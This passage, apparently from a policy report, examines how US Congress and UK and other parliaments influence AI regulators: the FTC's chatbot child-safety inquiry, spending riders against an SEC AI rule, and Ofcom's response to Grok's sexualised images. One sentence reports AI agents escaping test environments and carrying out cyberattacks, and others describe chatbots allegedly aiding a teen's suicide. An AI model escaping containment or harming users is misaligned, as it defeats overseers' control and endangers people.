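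During the same weeks, the Texas attorney general also opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, over mental health services he considered misleading. Late in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide. Meta said it would train its systems to avoid flirting with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them.

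On 4 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was about to demand internal documents from OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and others. On 11 September the FTC announced orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with the personal information that people reveal in conversation.

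PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that the companies had 45 days to answer. They also had to explain how they decide what sexual content to allow and supply figures on sexual output sent to underage users. Unlike a senator's letter, a 6(b) order is legally binding.

### The parents' testimony

The hearing took place on 16 September. Matthew Raine spoke about his son, and Megan Garcia about hers, who had died at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, described how a chatbot had harmed her son, who survived. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) testified for the American Psychological Association on what researchers know about young people's use of chatbots. Zuckerberg declined an invitation.

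Unlike witnesses at the 2023 and 2024 hearings, the parents could tell the subcommittee what a named product had said to a child, and in Adam Raine's case there were long records of the conversations. On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would try to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers. The company was also facing the Raines' lawsuit and the FTC's order, so the hearing explains the timing of the announcement better than the decision itself.

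Two days later Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, demanding documents and communications about their chatbot policies by 17 October. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) shows that he based the demand on the parents' testimony. All five companies or their parent companies had received FTC orders a week earlier. Hawley could subpoena the companies only if the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, agreed or members voted for it. His letters could still make more information public than the FTC's study, because a committee can release the documents it obtains, while the FTC has to protect companies' trade secrets and usually publishes only general findings.

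### What caused the FTC's inquiry

The FTC issued its orders before the hearing and Hawley's later demands, so neither can have caused them. Newspapers had already described the planned study on 4 September, so the hearing can at most have influenced the day the FTC chose for its announcement. The FTC might have hurried to get ahead of the hearing, since the Senate normally gives a week's notice.

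The August letters came before the orders, so they are more plausible causes. But they went to Meta, and Holyoak had already proposed a study ten weeks before Reuters published Meta's document. When the commission approved the orders, Holyoak cited the spring newspaper reports and her own June remarks. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) began with Adam Raine's death. The commission's announcement named no legislator.

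An idea one commissioner raises in June does not always become a study by September. In July the White House had told agencies, including the FTC, to show more restraint in investigating AI. According to PYMNTS's *FTC to Question Tech Companies About Risks Around AI-Powered Chatbots*, the *Journal* reported that the White House then approved this study. Trump had removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners earlier in the year (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*), so the three who voted for the orders were all Republicans. The commission was therefore unlikely to go ahead against the president's wishes, which fits Moe's emphasis on the president's role.

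In August, a shocking document, a dead teenager's parents and angry senators from the president's own party may have helped to persuade the White House that studying chatbots was safer than ignoring them. No public evidence separates the senators' influence from that of the news that angered them. The Texas attorney general, who does not answer to Congress, took action on the same subject that month, so the reporting could evidently prompt a law enforcer to act without Congress's help.

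Congress may also have influenced the FTC without sending a letter. Blackburn and Britt attended the June workshop as the agency's guests, and they or their staff could easily have talked to commissioners about chatbots.

The hearing's effect is easier to see in Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to keep minors off companion chatbots. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved bipartisan legislation of that kind, although its members admitted final passage would be difficult.

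### What the FTC has done since

Later letters mostly praised the inquiry and asked for more work like it. On 9 February 2026 Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate's committee on ageing, welcomed the FTC's work on children and warned of the danger to older adults and people with disabilities (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). The FTC's announcement had left out this group, to which the retiree in the Reuters story had belonged. A letter of 12 March, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), supports the study and urges the FTC to act against sellers of internet-connected toys that contain chatbots and make unproven educational claims. An agency can easily accept requests like these if they fit a study already under way, but the companies had received the FTC's questions months earlier.

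Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told MLex (2026) that June that the companies were cooperating, data was arriving, and he expected to publish a report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, and that he had kept the list of companies short so that the report would not be out of date when it was published. A short list also avoids some paperwork, because federal agencies generally need clearance from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more companies.

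Ferguson planned to find out what consumers expect from chatbots and then apply established rules against deception and unfairness, rather than sue first and learn about the market from the lawsuits. Meador had sounded more eager in September 2025, when he wrote that the commission should not hesitate to act if targeted investigations showed that companies had broken the law (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Ferguson's record on AI is cautious. Under him the commission has mostly pursued companies for false claims about their products. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that people had used to produce fake reviews, because the case put too great a burden on innovation.

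He also hoped that the report would help Congress and state legislators, who he said were relying on anecdotes and a few famous cases. Many legislators acted without waiting for it. By June 2026, lawmakers in more than 35 states had introduced or passed limits on companion chatbots, and at least seven states had enacted rules on how the chatbots deal with minors. Families had filed at least 20 wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI. Ferguson praised Florida's suit but did not file a similar one.

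The FTC has meanwhile turned to other questions about the same companies. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about political bias in chatbots. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September the FTC confirmed it was investigating these companies over risks to consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Members of Congress held a hearing on AI agents in September, but the FTC had opened its investigation in the summer.

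Unlike the chatbot study, that investigation can lead to penalties. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the CBS and ABC reports, notes that officials had not specified which conduct they were examining, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers harm to children.

The industry is changing faster than Ferguson hoped. Character.AI, which in 2025 stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and proposed to sell its users' data, including chats with children. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect the data. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy adviser. *DOJ raises privacy concerns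 over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office quoted the company's own chatbot promising users that it would share nothing without their permission. A year earlier, the FTC had asked Character.AI, among other things, how it used and shared such conversations, but the FTC's report is not due until 2027.

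## Spending bills: riders, ordered reports and budgets

A letter or a hearing can make an agency uncomfortable about going ahead with a rule, but cannot stop the rule. Congress can do that by putting a limitation rider in a yearly spending bill. Legislators also use these bills to order studies, and publish accompanying reports with further instructions.

### How a rider becomes law

Each chamber's Appropriations Committee divides the government among twelve subcommittees. One of them funds both the SEC and the FTC, and another funds both the EEOC and NIST. A subcommittee's chair and staff write the first draft of its bill. A limitation rider can be added at that stage, at the full committee's meeting, or as an amendment on the House floor. The House generally bars clauses in spending bills that change existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations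 Measures* (2016), but it allows limitation riders because they only withhold money. It also has a set process for voting on amendments that add them. The Senate has no such process, and its rules allow some changes to existing law in spending bills.

Negotiators from the two chambers then settle on one text. Many partisan riders are dropped at this stage because a spending bill normally needs 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, and therefore some from the minority party. A president finds it hard to block a rider that survives because he cannot veto a single clause, and if he vetoes the whole bill, the agencies it funds may have to close. This is one reason Congress turns to spending bills when ordinary bills are stuck, as Ryan and Minkoff argue in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*.

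When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that carries forward the previous year's funding levels and conditions. Existing riders then stay in force, and new ones usually have to wait.

Riders on rulemaking come in four types, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, which examined the spending law for 2008. Congress can forbid an agency to finish a particular rule, regulate a subject at all, or enforce an existing rule. It can also delay a rule until the agency meets a condition. Congress has renewed some of these riders every year, including one barring the SEC from writing rules about companies' disclosure of their political contributions, as Davis Polk's *Spending Bill Prohibits SEC Any Political Contributions Disclosure* describes.

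### How often Congress uses riders

The most thorough count of riders is the political scientist Jason MacDonald's *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010). It uses two data sets, one of the riders in bills that the House Appropriations Committee approved from 1993 to 2002 and one of every rider from 1989 to 2009 that blocked a regulation. MacDonald found that Congress uses riders regularly, including on prominent issues, and uses more of them when its majorities disagree with the president.

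*Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald, 2013) tracks riders that blocked regulations from year to year. Riders begin with "no" or "none", so MacDonald searched the spending laws for those words and read each result. He found 105 distinct riders of this kind. They lasted 4.9 years on average, but the median was two years, and a few lasted for decades. Together they total about 512 years of riders over a 21-year period, or roughly two dozen in force in a typical year. Agencies issue several thousand rules a year, so riders block only a tiny share.

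MacDonald then estimated what made Congress drop a rider. If a Congress at odds with the president had created the rider and one party later took control of both branches, Congress was 40% to 72% more likely to drop it, depending on the model. If control stayed divided, Congress was about a quarter less likely to drop it, but this result was weak and appeared only in some models. Riders on independent commissions, such as the SEC and the FTC, seemed to last much longer than others, though the estimate is imprecise. MacDonald had expected this, since a friendly new president has less power to make a commission change course.

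One of the 105 riders concerned pesticide fees. In 1999 the EPA proposed to charge manufacturers more for checking pesticide residues on food. The Republican Congress could not count on President Clinton to overrule the agency, so it barred the EPA from spending money to impose the new fees. Congress renewed the ban each year until it wrote its own fee schedule into law.

### What a dropped rider can win

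MacDonald also argues that a rider can change policy without becoming law. In 2001 the Bush administration planned to let Mexican trucking companies operate across the United States, after Mexico won an arbitration case under the North American trade agreement. The House voted to bar the Transportation Department from processing the companies' applications. Negotiators dropped the ban after the White House threatened a veto. In return, Congress got $140 million for border inspection stations and wrote safety standards for the trucks into the bill.

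The House got that bargain because the administration wanted something from the same bill. MacDonald offers the case as an illustration, and people are more likely to remember a rider dropped in exchange for a concession than the many dropped for nothing. An agency can also respond to a pending rider by hurrying to finish its rule. In July 2020 the Democratic-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have blocked two SEC proposals, one on securities offerings and one on shareholder votes. The same bill would have raised the SEC's budget by more than $100 million (Flook 2020, *House Appropriations Committee Backs $100 million SEC Budget Boost, Rulemaking Restrictions*). The SEC adopted both rules that autumn, before Congress had finished the year's spending law.

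### Report language

Committees have more freedom with report language, because the other chamber and the president do not have to agree to it. A subcommittee's staff write the report under the chair's direction, and the full committee approves it. Aherne (2023) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that report language affects how agencies interpret a spending law.

Most report language is not law, but Congress can make it binding by referring to it in a law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* describes. The spending act for 2008 did this for some figures in its explanatory statement, and GAO concluded that the affected agencies had to spend the money as the statement specified.

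In *Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Nonstatutory Policymaking in Congress*, Bolton (2022) studied when committees rely on these reports, using those that the House and Senate Appropriations Committees wrote for fiscal years 1923 to 2019. He measured each report's length and built an index of the reports, deadlines and advance notices it demanded of agencies. He compared both with the political distance between the committee and the president, measured by party and voting record, and with gridlock, meaning how hard it was for Congress to pass laws given its members' views.

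Committees wrote longer reports with more demands when the other party held the presidency and gridlock was high. When gridlock was low, a president from the other party made no detectable difference. This fits Bolton's argument that committees fall back on report language when they cannot legislate. It also suggests that committees would write many instructions on AI, since Congress has passed few laws on it.

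Bolton's data show what committees demanded but not whether agencies complied. He reasons that agencies have strong incentives to comply because appropriators stay in their posts for years and can punish an agency later with hearings, document requests or tighter terms. That is plausible, and earlier studies also describe agencies as careful to comply.

Letters may influence agencies less than spending provisions do. Congress stopped using earmarks, which direct money to named local projects, in 2011, so members began writing to agencies on behalf of projects instead. When budget cuts threatened airport control towers, many members wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration to keep their local tower open. MacDonald and two colleagues studied which towers the agency spared and concluded that members had less influence through such letters than they had through earmarks.

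### The SEC's rule on predictive analytics

The clearest attempt to stop an AI rule through a spending bill concerned an SEC proposal. A trading app can learn which prompts lead a customer to trade more often, which may earn the firm money at the customer's expense. In July 2023 the SEC, under chair Gary Gensler, proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to find such conflicts of interest in their software and eliminate or neutralise them, rather than simply disclose them.

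Republicans objected first. On 22 September four of them, including Representative Ann Wagner and Senator Mike Rounds, wrote to Gensler that the proposal was really an attempt to rewrite existing investor protection rules, according to *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal* (Office of Rep. Ann Wagner, 2023). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's senior Republican, called the proposal a "power grab". InvestmentNews' *SEC Chair Gensler fires back at GOP critics* reported that some Democrats on the committee also criticised the SEC's agenda.

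The House committee's spending bill for fiscal 2024 already contained riders against other SEC proposals, including a rule on how advisers safeguard clients' assets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Spending Bill Kills SEC Custody Rule, Curbs CAT Data Collection* (2023). Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, offered a floor amendment that would have barred the SEC from using money to "finalize, implement, or enforce" the AI proposal (Norman, 2023, *Amendment to H.R. 4664, as Reported*). The House approved the amendment, but a lobbyist for investment advisers quoted in InvestmentNews' *GOP riders to stop SEC rules face difficult legislative path* expected very few such riders to survive because Democrats controlled the Senate. House leaders then pulled the bill before a final vote, and the spending law that Congress passed in March 2024 did not include the ban.

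The objections from both parties were more detailed. On 24 May 2024 Rounds, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and two other senators asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal and not reissue it without major changes. Rounds, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) argued that "covered technologies" would include nearly everything a firm used, even spreadsheet formulas, and that a firm would have a conflict whenever its software took the firm's own interest into account, even if the customer wanted the same thing. They added that brokers and advisers already had to put customers first, whatever technology they used, and that the SEC had enforced this.

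The complaint about breadth was strong, and the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee had drafted a similar warning. The argument that existing law was enough was weaker, because a broker's duty to put the customer first applies to recommendations. The SEC also wanted to cover prompts such as notifications and on-screen confetti after a trade, which may not count as recommendations.

In a speech that same month, Gensler said he had asked staff to reconsider the proposal, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda* (2024). He wanted a modified version, and withdrawal was not under consideration, PLANADVISER's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* reported. The agenda he released in July planned a second proposal for around October, according to Orrick's *SEC to issue second rounds of NPRM for RIA custody rule* (2024),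 but the SEC never issued one. A federal appeals court had struck down SEC rules for private funds in June, and its narrow reading of a provision that the AI proposal also relied on may have made redrafting harder. Gensler left in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC, now led by Trump's appointee Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others on subjects including shareholder votes, advisers' cybersecurity and stock exchange fees. In its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to finish any of the proposals and would have to publish a new one to regulate in those areas.

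### What stopped the proposal

The rider had no legal effect because it never became law. It also does little to explain the withdrawal, since Atkins did not want the rule anyway. The commission withdrew fourteen proposals at once as part of a change in its general approach to regulation. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) noted that most observers had already doubted the commission would adopt them.

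Gensler's retreat in May 2024 is harder to explain, because no ban was about to take effect. Congress had passed a spending law without the rider two months earlier. He might have feared a new ban. In June 2024 House appropriators proposed cutting the SEC's operating budget to $2 billion, $144 million below its then-current level and $589 million below its request, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Spending Bill Cuts SEC Budget, Curbs CAT Data Collection* (2024). They also wanted to cap spending on enforcement. But that bill came after his speech, and Congress never passed it.

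Other pressures were at least as strong. Freewritings (2025) attributes Gensler's commitment to repropose the rule to negative comments to the SEC. He had also told senators that nearly all his rules had changed after public feedback, so revising one was routine for him. The letter of 24 May came too close to his speech to have prompted much of the reconsideration, but members of Congress had been sending similar objections since the previous autumn. Democratic critics probably mattered more than the rider, because they showed that his own party would not defend the proposal as written.

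If the SEC had finished the rule in spring 2024, Atkins would probably have had to repeal it through another round of proposal and public comment, and firms might have had to prepare for it in the meantime. CMS's rule for Medicare insurers lasted into the new administration because the agency had finished it in 2023. The critics who slowed the SEC down therefore contributed to the end of its rule, although the change of leadership is what ended it. There is no evidence of how much of the delay came from legislators and how much from the industry.

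The SEC has not ruled out regulating AI. It held a public discussion on AI in finance in 2025, and its representatives have described such events as preparation for future proposals, according to Freewritings.

### The FTC's report on online harms

Congress did the opposite in the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2021, which became law in December 2020. It ordered the FTC to report on whether and how AI could "identify, remove, or take any other appropriate action" against harmful material online. Akin Gump's *FTC Report on AI* (2022) lists deepfakes, fake reviews and hate crimes among the examples Congress gave, which also included scams, illegal opioid sales, child sexual exploitation and incitement to violence. Congress was treating AI mainly as a possible remedy for these harms.

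On 16 June 2022 the FTC voted four to one to send its report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, to Congress. FTC staff warned against relying on AI tools, which they considered prone to error and bias and likely to encourage more surveillance of users. They advised legislators to focus on laws that would keep such tools from causing further harm. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that "nobody should treat AI as the solution" to harmful content, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *FTC Issues Report on Using AI to Address Online Harms*.

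Commissioner Noah Phillips, who cast the dissenting vote, said the FTC had neither done the study Congress required nor consulted outside experts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms*. FTC chair Lina Khan disagreed about the research. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation Report*, Khan (2022) thanked the staff for extensive interviews with interested parties, including other government bodies, and pointed out that several of the harms on Congress's list fell outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

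The order clearly caused the report, since it came first, the FTC cited it, and the agency had no obvious reason of its own to study material it could not police. But Congress did not control the conclusion. The FTC used the report to signal its own wider plans for AI while also preparing rules on privacy, as Privacy World's *FTC Signals Intention to Begin Rulemaking on Privacy and AI* (2022) observed. An agency that has to write a report can use it to argue for what it already wanted. The order therefore took up staff time but did little to change the FTC's priorities.

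### AI in recent spending bills

Congress has enacted few AI provisions of this kind since. Norman's ban failed in the fiscal 2024 bill and could not become law the following year, because Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution on largely the same terms. However, negotiators used the 2024 explanatory statement to set aside up to $10 million for the government's new AI testing centre at NIST.

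A rider aimed at a present harm did better in committee. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar funding for a pilot in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments. Members of both parties supported the ban, which followed years of complaints about insurers' algorithms. CMS began the pilot in six states in January 2026, before Congress had finished that year's spending bill.

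The largest attempt to use a budget bill to set AI policy targeted the states. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a reconciliation bill, a type of tax and budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Republican senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, so a state that regulated AI could lose some of its grants. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

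### Asking auditors about too much regulation

Some legislators have since turned to a slower way of pressing for less regulation. In February 2026 Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Jay Obernolte, who chairs its research subcommittee, asked GAO for a "comprehensive review" of federal and state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape*. They were concerned that states were writing their own rules before Congress set a national framework. Two months earlier Trump had ordered agencies to identify state AI rules his administration considered "cumbersome". Obernolte said he hoped Congress could go straight to a national framework without another attempt at a moratorium.

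The request puts no direct pressure on any regulator, since GAO can only report and recommend. But Babin and Obernolte asked GAO to go well beyond the federal duties it had counted in 2025 and include existing laws that agencies could apply to AI, which would cover the old statutes that the FTC and the EEOC depend on. Legislators who favour light regulation could use the inventory to choose which rules to override, and those who favour more could use it to find gaps.

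## Parliaments in Britain, the European Union, the Netherlands and Australia

American voters choose Congress and the president separately, so legislators have to press agencies from outside, with letters, subpoenas and budgets. In Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, ministers stay in office only while the lower house of parliament supports them. They answer members' questions in person and may have to account for a regulator's failure within days. But members of governing parties are reluctant to embarrass their own ministers, and legislators have less control over spending than Congress does. British MPs do not write limitation riders, because ministers propose the spending and MPs in practice approve it unchanged.

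British MPs' main tool is the select committee, a cross-party group that follows one department or subject. It chooses its own inquiries, summons ministers and regulators to answer questions in public, and publishes recommendations. By convention the government is expected to reply in writing within two months, and regulators usually reply too. An official who rejects a recommendation has to give a reason, whereas the US Department of Health and Human Services gave House Democrats none in 2025. A committee cannot impose legal duties on anyone, as the law firm HFW notes in *AI in financial services*, its briefing on one committee report.

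The political scientists Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tracked recommendations that seven select committees made between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of them and carried out a similar share. They were more likely to accept small changes than large ones. As with the American hearings Feinstein studied, governments had probably already planned some of the changes they made.

The European Parliament has a stronger power, because it negotiates the text of EU laws with the member states' governments. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose those laws. Members who dislike how the Commission applies a law can therefore try to rewrite it when the Commission next proposes changes to it.

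### British regulators publish their AI plans

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, under the powers they already had. It decided against a general AI law for the time being and expected the regulators to publish guidance within a year.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on AI governance on 31 August 2023. The report listed twelve challenges, from bias and privacy to the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee wanted a short AI bill in the next session of Parliament and a study of whether regulators had enough staff and power to regulate AI. On 6 February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and offered £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools. The committee published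 its final report on 28 May, after the regulators' plans and during the election campaign. The MPs called the £10 million clearly insufficient and urged the next government to be ready to legislate.

Ministers had decided to work through regulators five months before the committee's interim report, and had already set a rough timetable for guidance. The MPs' criticisms, which ministers were answering that winter, may have helped to produce the firm deadline, but the MPs did not get the bill or the money they wanted.

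The plans mostly explained existing duties. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, described, for example, how its rules on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities already covered AI. The harms that gained attention were therefore those already regulated, such as biased lending or unsafe medical software. None of the regulators that published plans was responsible for supervising frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

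Ministers dealt with those models separately and without much prompting from MPs. They announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an AI Safety Institute that November to test models before release. In its May 2024 report, the committee raised concerns that some developers had not given the institute access to their models in time, and asked the next government to name any that refused. But the institute had no legal power to demand access, so complaints from MPs could do little more than embarrass a company.

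### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee, which oversees finance, made more specific demands. It opened an inquiry into AI in financial services on 3 February 2025, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). On 15 October it questioned two witnesses from the FCA and two from the Bank of England, which looks after the stability of the financial system. The Bank's witnesses included Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, according to the transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

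The committee published its report on 20 January 2026. MPs accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. They made three main demands:

- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish practical guidance on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects senior managers to understand.
- The FCA and the Bank should run stress tests, which estimate how firms would cope with an imagined crisis, for market shocks caused by AI.
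- By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Designation would bring them under the financial regulators' supervision.

All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports. On 16 March, just before the two-month deadline, the Bank wrote to the committee about its response, which it sent on 1 April. The committee published the replies on 16 April.

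The Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), written by a deputy governor, listed years of work. In 2022 the Bank asked firms how its rules should treat AI. In 2023 it issued principles on managing model risk, written with AI in mind. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee set out four ways AI could threaten financial stability, including banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers and changes in cyberattacks.

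Most of this work came before the report, and some before the inquiry, so the MPs did not start it. But much of it consisted of studying AI, meeting firms and explaining existing rules, which an MP who wanted new obligations could see as waiting. Breeden argued for holding back, saying that the technology was changing too quickly for detailed rules and that many firms saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. The Financial Policy Committee judged that firms' use of advanced AI did not yet put the whole financial system at risk, but that the risk might grow quickly. The MPs worried that a regulator that waits for that growth to appear in its surveys may have little time left to act.

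The Bank only partly accepted the recommendation on stress tests. It promised to study a range of AI scenarios so that its wider tests would cover them, and to add AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences, but it did not promise a separate AI stress test. Breeden also noted that she had discussed the idea in a speech in October 2024, as had Hall in his evidence to the inquiry. Officials who want to do something can suggest it to a committee, which may later recommend it to them, and the committee may have taken this recommendation partly from the Bank's own people.

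On 27 January, a week after the committee's report, the FCA launched a review of how AI might transform retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, according to A&O Shearman's *Mills review, artificial intelligence (AI) in retail banking and financial services* (2026). The FCA had probably started planning the review before the committee reported, though HFW notes that it mentioned the committee's interest when it announced the review. The review's report made seven recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The FCA would re-examine the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months and publish examples of good and poor practice.

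The FCA published those examples in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, ten weeks before the committee's deadline. It drew them from its supervision of firms and from schemes that let firms test AI under its oversight. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples help firms apply the existing rules and create no new ones.

This is the strongest British evidence that a committee influenced a regulator on AI. The FCA delivered something close to what the MPs had asked for, and on time. But firms responding to the 2022 consultation had said that live guidance or examples of best practice would help, so the committee was asking for something the industry also wanted. The FCA also didn't need anyone's permission to publish examples.

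The demand about AI and cloud suppliers made slower progress. The regulators had finished their rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. It told the committee that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation has legal consequences for some of the world's largest companies, so the Treasury must be able to defend each decision. The MPs had asked for attention to both harm to individual customers and the danger of a shared failure. Guidance on the first came within the year, but action on the second still depended on a ministerial decision.

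Some work on larger risks went ahead without a demand from MPs. The Bank was studying with foreign counterparts whether AI trading agents might all behave alike in a financial crisis and make it worse. It was also working with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) on the risks of frontier AI agents.

### Grok, Ofcom and the order of events

Three weeks before the Treasury Committee published its report, MPs had begun to press a different regulator about sexualised images made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use on the social network X or by itself. In December 2025 Musk announced an image-editing feature, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. MPs later wrote in an open letter, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), that Grok had generated millions of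 sexualised images, including thousands that appeared to show children.

One legislator raised the issue before the regulator did, though only in a question to a government department. Parallel Parliament's *X Corp* (2026) records that on 2 January 2026 the legislator asked whether the technology department had discussed Grok and child safety with X. On Monday 5 January Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, contacted X and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users. When the department answered the question on 7 January, it could say that Ofcom was looking into the matter urgently.

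Most of the pressure came after Ofcom first contacted X. On 7 January the Commons Women and Equalities Committee stopped using X (iKNOW Politics, *Commons women and equalities committee stop using X*, 2026). The same day David Hanson, a Home Office minister, told legislators that the government would step in if Ofcom did not (Figueiredo, *UK govt pledges to act on X's Grok intimate deepfakes*, 2026).

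Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Ofcom on 9 January 2026. The listing in the committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Chief Executive of Ofcom* (2026) misprints the year as 2025. The same day, seventeen Conservative MPs wrote to Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, to complain about Ofcom's lack of enforcement on X. X had just restricted image creation to paying subscribers. The MPs' organiser, Caroline Dinenage, said this had only "turned criminals into X's paying customers" (*Conservative MPs Call Out "Wholly Unacceptable" Lack of Ofcom Enforcement on X*, 2026). Kendall said she wanted to hear Ofcom's next steps in "days not weeks", according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

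Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on Monday 12 January, the first working day after the Friday deadline, which it had set before the committees wrote. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" and its own quick assessment of X's answers, and did not mention any MP's letter (Ofcom, 2026).

The letters could still have made Ofcom less willing to give X more time, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of statements by ministers and the prime minister, and of the news coverage that had upset all of them. MPs also disagreed about Ofcom's response. Dinenage's group thought it slow, while 48 MPs who signed the open letter on 3 February called it "swift, but reactive" and asked the government for rules to prevent such images. Helen Hayes, the chair of the Education Committee, wrote after the investigation had opened to support it and ask for regular updates (FE News' *MPs 'deeply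 alarmed' by Grok AI images, says Education Committee Chair*).

If Parliament made a mistake, it was in how it had written the Online Safety Act. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act. Ofcom could investigate X for letting the images spread but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones, and no letter from MPs could have given it that power.

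Onwurah's committee had identified the gap well before the scandal. In July 2025 it recommended a law that would explicitly cover generative AI, and the government replied that the existing act covered much of the content. Kendall softened that position in December, when she told the committee that she would look at how to regulate chatbots. On 12 January Onwurah asked her in the Commons to accept the committee's recommendations. Kendall answered that her officials had found gaps and that she wanted to "plug them", by legislation if necessary, as Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026) shows.

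Two days later Onwurah warned that the government's planned ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones, might not cover Grok. Kendall had written to her that the ban would apply to apps with no other purpose, and Grok has many other uses. MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) describes the exchange.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, created offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. It also required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The government promised to bring chatbots within the Online Safety Act, and lawyers expected it to do so through later regulations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

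Members of Parliament therefore followed Ofcom on the investigation but were ahead of the government on the law. Parliament had also been ahead of the government on sexual deepfakes of adults. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, had campaigned to make creating them an offence, and Parliament did so in a data law in 2025. Ministers brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026, after Grok's images had spread.

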